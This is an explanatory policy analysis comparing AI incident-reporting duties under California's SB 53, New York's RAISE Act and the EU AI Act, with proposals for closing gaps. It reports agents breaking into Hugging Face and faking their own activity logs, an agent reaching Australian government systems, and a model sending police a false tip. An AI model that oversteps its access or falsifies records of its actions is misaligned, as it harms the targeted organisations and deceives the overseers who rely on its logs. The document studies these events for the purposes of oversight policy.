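The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

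| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | The four categories above | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary, first due on 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Much the same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or 24 hours as in California | Annual reports from the state on AI safety risks |
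| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Similar | – | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents", mostly those that caused harm | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, postponed | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incidents" | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest | No duty to publish |

To comply with Article 55, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice that sets more exact deadlines. Those that sign it must report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

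California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so journalists cannot get the reports through records requests. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) made this its main criticism of the RAISE Act.

The United States has no general federal reporting duty for AI. CNA reported in September 2026 that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it. By contrast, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data.

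In October 2026 the White House demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but it did not change the law. Its Super Intelligence Force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to alert the government. The next day NIST and two security agencies published their voluntary practices. According to Hoefer, these ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. They also create channels for reporting near misses. In early November Hoefer described the government as still building this reporting system.

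### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In August 2026 a California official told state legislators that the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The breach caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

The deception category comes closest to covering the breach. Mission Local says that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. The breach therefore arguably qualifies, if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under SB 53 the developer makes that judgement first, and the state may never hear of an incident the developer decides not to report.

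OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. The notification is weak evidence that the Act's reporting duty improves coverage, because Hugging Face and OpenAI also announced the breach publicly. Stronger evidence would be an incident that regulators learned about only because of the law.

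California's narrow definition was a political choice. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. They limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also narrowed its law before it took effect. An earlier version, described in Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, covered incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

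State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can check how officials would have applied it.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) identify other harms that such definitions miss. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour of people who had not consented. Millions of such images do severe harm, even if each does only moderate harm. SB 53 has no rule for adding these harms together because its catastrophic threshold refers to a single incident. European financial rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues selected the ten incidents they studied, so their findings can show that gaps exist but not what share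 of harm falls into them.

### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that governments:

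1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly
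7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

Nobody has firmly attributed the attempts to hack Canada's national archive to a developer, and tracing agents would help with this. Independent investigations would fill a gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. OpenAI set dates for METR that covered only 18 days, although the company had detected irregular behaviour as early as May, according to Mission Local.

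The first two proposals would probably bring the breach within a state's mandate, as well as many minor events. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026. If a tenth of 30,000 episodes counted as near misses, a state office would receive 3,000 reports. It could develop a backlog like the one at the National Vulnerability Database unless it let developers group similar events and sent only the serious ones for investigation.

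### Keeping reporters and the people who process reports

A duty to report works better if the regulator can tell who has ignored it. NHTSA could do so while companies had to file every month even if they had no crashes. If ten AI developers had to file on the same terms and only nine did, the regulator would know which one to contact. A company may also hesitate to sign a false "nothing to report" return, since someone could later prove it wrong.

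SB 53 does not require such returns for incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that oversees the law, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The law's closest equivalent to such a return is the summary of risks from internal use of models, which the largest developers must send to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Because these summaries are confidential, the state can notice if one is missing but the public cannot.

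Reports from several groups can fill gaps in what any one group reports. In the American system for reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied only 7 per cent of reports but added details to another 7 per cent that others had filed, according to Wei and Heim. California and New York will accept reports from the public, though outsiders rarely see what happens inside an AI laboratory.

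Employees do see problems, and they need protection if they are to report them. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill. An engineer in another role who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected legal violations. That law might not cover reports of behaviour that is alarming but legal.

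Companies also want protection, mainly from lawsuits and fines. In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed safe harbours from legal liability and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The penalties matter because a safe harbour alone would also protect a company that reported its minor incidents and hid the serious ones. The long-running aviation scheme only partly supports safe harbours for companies, because it protects individual pilots rather than airlines.

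Reporting systems also need money to process reports. New York's law requires large developers to pay a share of the state's administrative costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This funding is more secure than the sponsorship AIID is trying out, because a developer cannot withdraw its payment when it dislikes the results. But the funding may not grow as fast as the number of reports. Publishing the number of unprocessed reports every month would give early warning of a shortfall.

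### Deadlines and the three dates

In the 2026 disclosures, most of the known delay came before the developer discovered the incident, and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that part. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent police a false tip, and another nine to tell the police. If both state laws had covered the tip, their deadlines would have applied only to those nine days, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

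Deadlines would help more in cases like one in Australia, where an agent developed by OpenAI gained access to government systems in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Australia has since agreed to consider a mandatory deadline for reporting AI incidents.

The wording of a deadline also affects how long a company can delay reporting. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and a company might argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation ends. New York's text, published by the New York State Senate, leaves less room for this argument because its 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

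Either rule could discourage a company from looking for incidents, because it has no deadline to meet until it finds an incident. The EU's code of practice counters this by requiring developers that sign it to search news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a way to report problems.

To show where delays occur, a report needs the dates of the event, its discovery and the report itself. SB 53 requires the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so the state can't tell from the required details whether a developer met the 15-day deadline, although it could ask for more information.

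Short deadlines increase the risk of mistakes, such as the explanation that Anthropic published in July and later withdrew. California and New York allow developers to amend their reports but do not require it. The European code requires updates every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Changing a definition without breaking the series

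If a state followed GovAI's advice and started counting near misses, its total could jump from 3 one year to 43 the next, even though the number of harmful incidents had stayed at 3. The state could show that the new definition caused the jump by giving each definition a version number, printing that number beside every figure, and counting under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

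SB 53 has a similar rule for developers' safety policies, including the thresholds they use to judge dangerous capabilities. A large developer that materially changes its policy must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the law does not require the developer to assess the same model under both versions, so readers may still be unable to tell whether a model below the new threshold would have crossed the old one.

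A definition can also cover less over time if nobody updates it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that developers may learn to train more capable and more dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. If so, a rising share of risky models would fall outside SB 53 even if every company obeyed it. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

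Another clause could break California's series of incident counts. The state may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard, which need not require them to send anything to California. If five of ten developers switched, the state's count could halve without any change in the number of incidents. The state would need to report in its annual summary how many had switched.

### Helping readers understand a low number

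California's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law defines a reportable incident so narrowly that the total could easily be zero. A zero could mean that no qualifying incident happened, that developers failed to detect one, or that they broke the law by not reporting one. Even a newspaper that accurately reported the total as zero would probably lead many readers to think that nothing serious had gone wrong.

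The summary would be easier to interpret if it also stated how many developers had to report and how many had confirmed that they had nothing to report. A public list of developers that sent neither a report nor a confirmation would help more, but the law requires the summary to be anonymised. New York will at least know which large developers to expect reports from, because they have to register with the state.

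Readers also need to know how much use or testing an incident count covers. In its July announcement, Anthropic reported finding three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about two per 100,000. If it found six the following year, readers would need to know whether it had searched 141,000 runs or a million. SB 53 requires four things in an incident report, and none of them is a measure of use or testing.

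The law handles gaps in published documents better. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details from its safety policy or model reports, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and an investigator may be able to obtain it later.

### Do mandates weaken voluntary disclosure?

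Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that voluntary disclosure is too uneven to rely on. California's legislature gave this reason in SB 53, writing that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient reporting. A legal duty to report should improve coverage of the incidents it defines, but there is no published evidence yet that SB 53 has done so.

One objection to mandates is that they make companies more cautious about what they volunteer. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Since the threat of fines also deters people from reporting, Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for punishment.

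Nobody has measured this effect for AI. Developers published more accounts of incidents after SB 53 took effect than before, which suggests that the law has not stopped them from publishing. But they also had more incidents to disclose, and Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the main ones. A better test will be possible after January 2027, when New York's deadline applies. The objection would look stronger if frontier developers then published less than before while companies just below the 10²⁶ threshold did not.

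Critics also worry that mandates move information out of public view, and the history of SB 53 partly supports this. An earlier version would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from models used internally, whereas the final law requires them to send summaries to the state in confidence. The earlier version never became law, so the change does not prove that the public lost information it already had. Confidentiality may also persuade companies to tell the state more than they would tell the public. There is no evidence that any developer has replaced a public account with a report to a regulator, but outsiders would struggle to detect this.

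The best-supported objection to a mandate is that it can write a narrow definition into law. The best-known AI incident of 2026, in which a company's agents broke into another company, fell below California's reporting threshold, and New York has adopted almost the same wording. A company can therefore have such an incident and still truthfully say that it had no reportable incidents that year.

But a narrow definition also has advantages. NHTSA stopped collecting reports of many minor crashes because they did little to help find defects. Legislators could keep a short deadline for the most serious incidents and ask for a quarterly count of the rest. For ongoing harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the usual rate and alert the authorities when it changes abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses. This would require developers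 to agree on what to count, but OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories for psychological harm.
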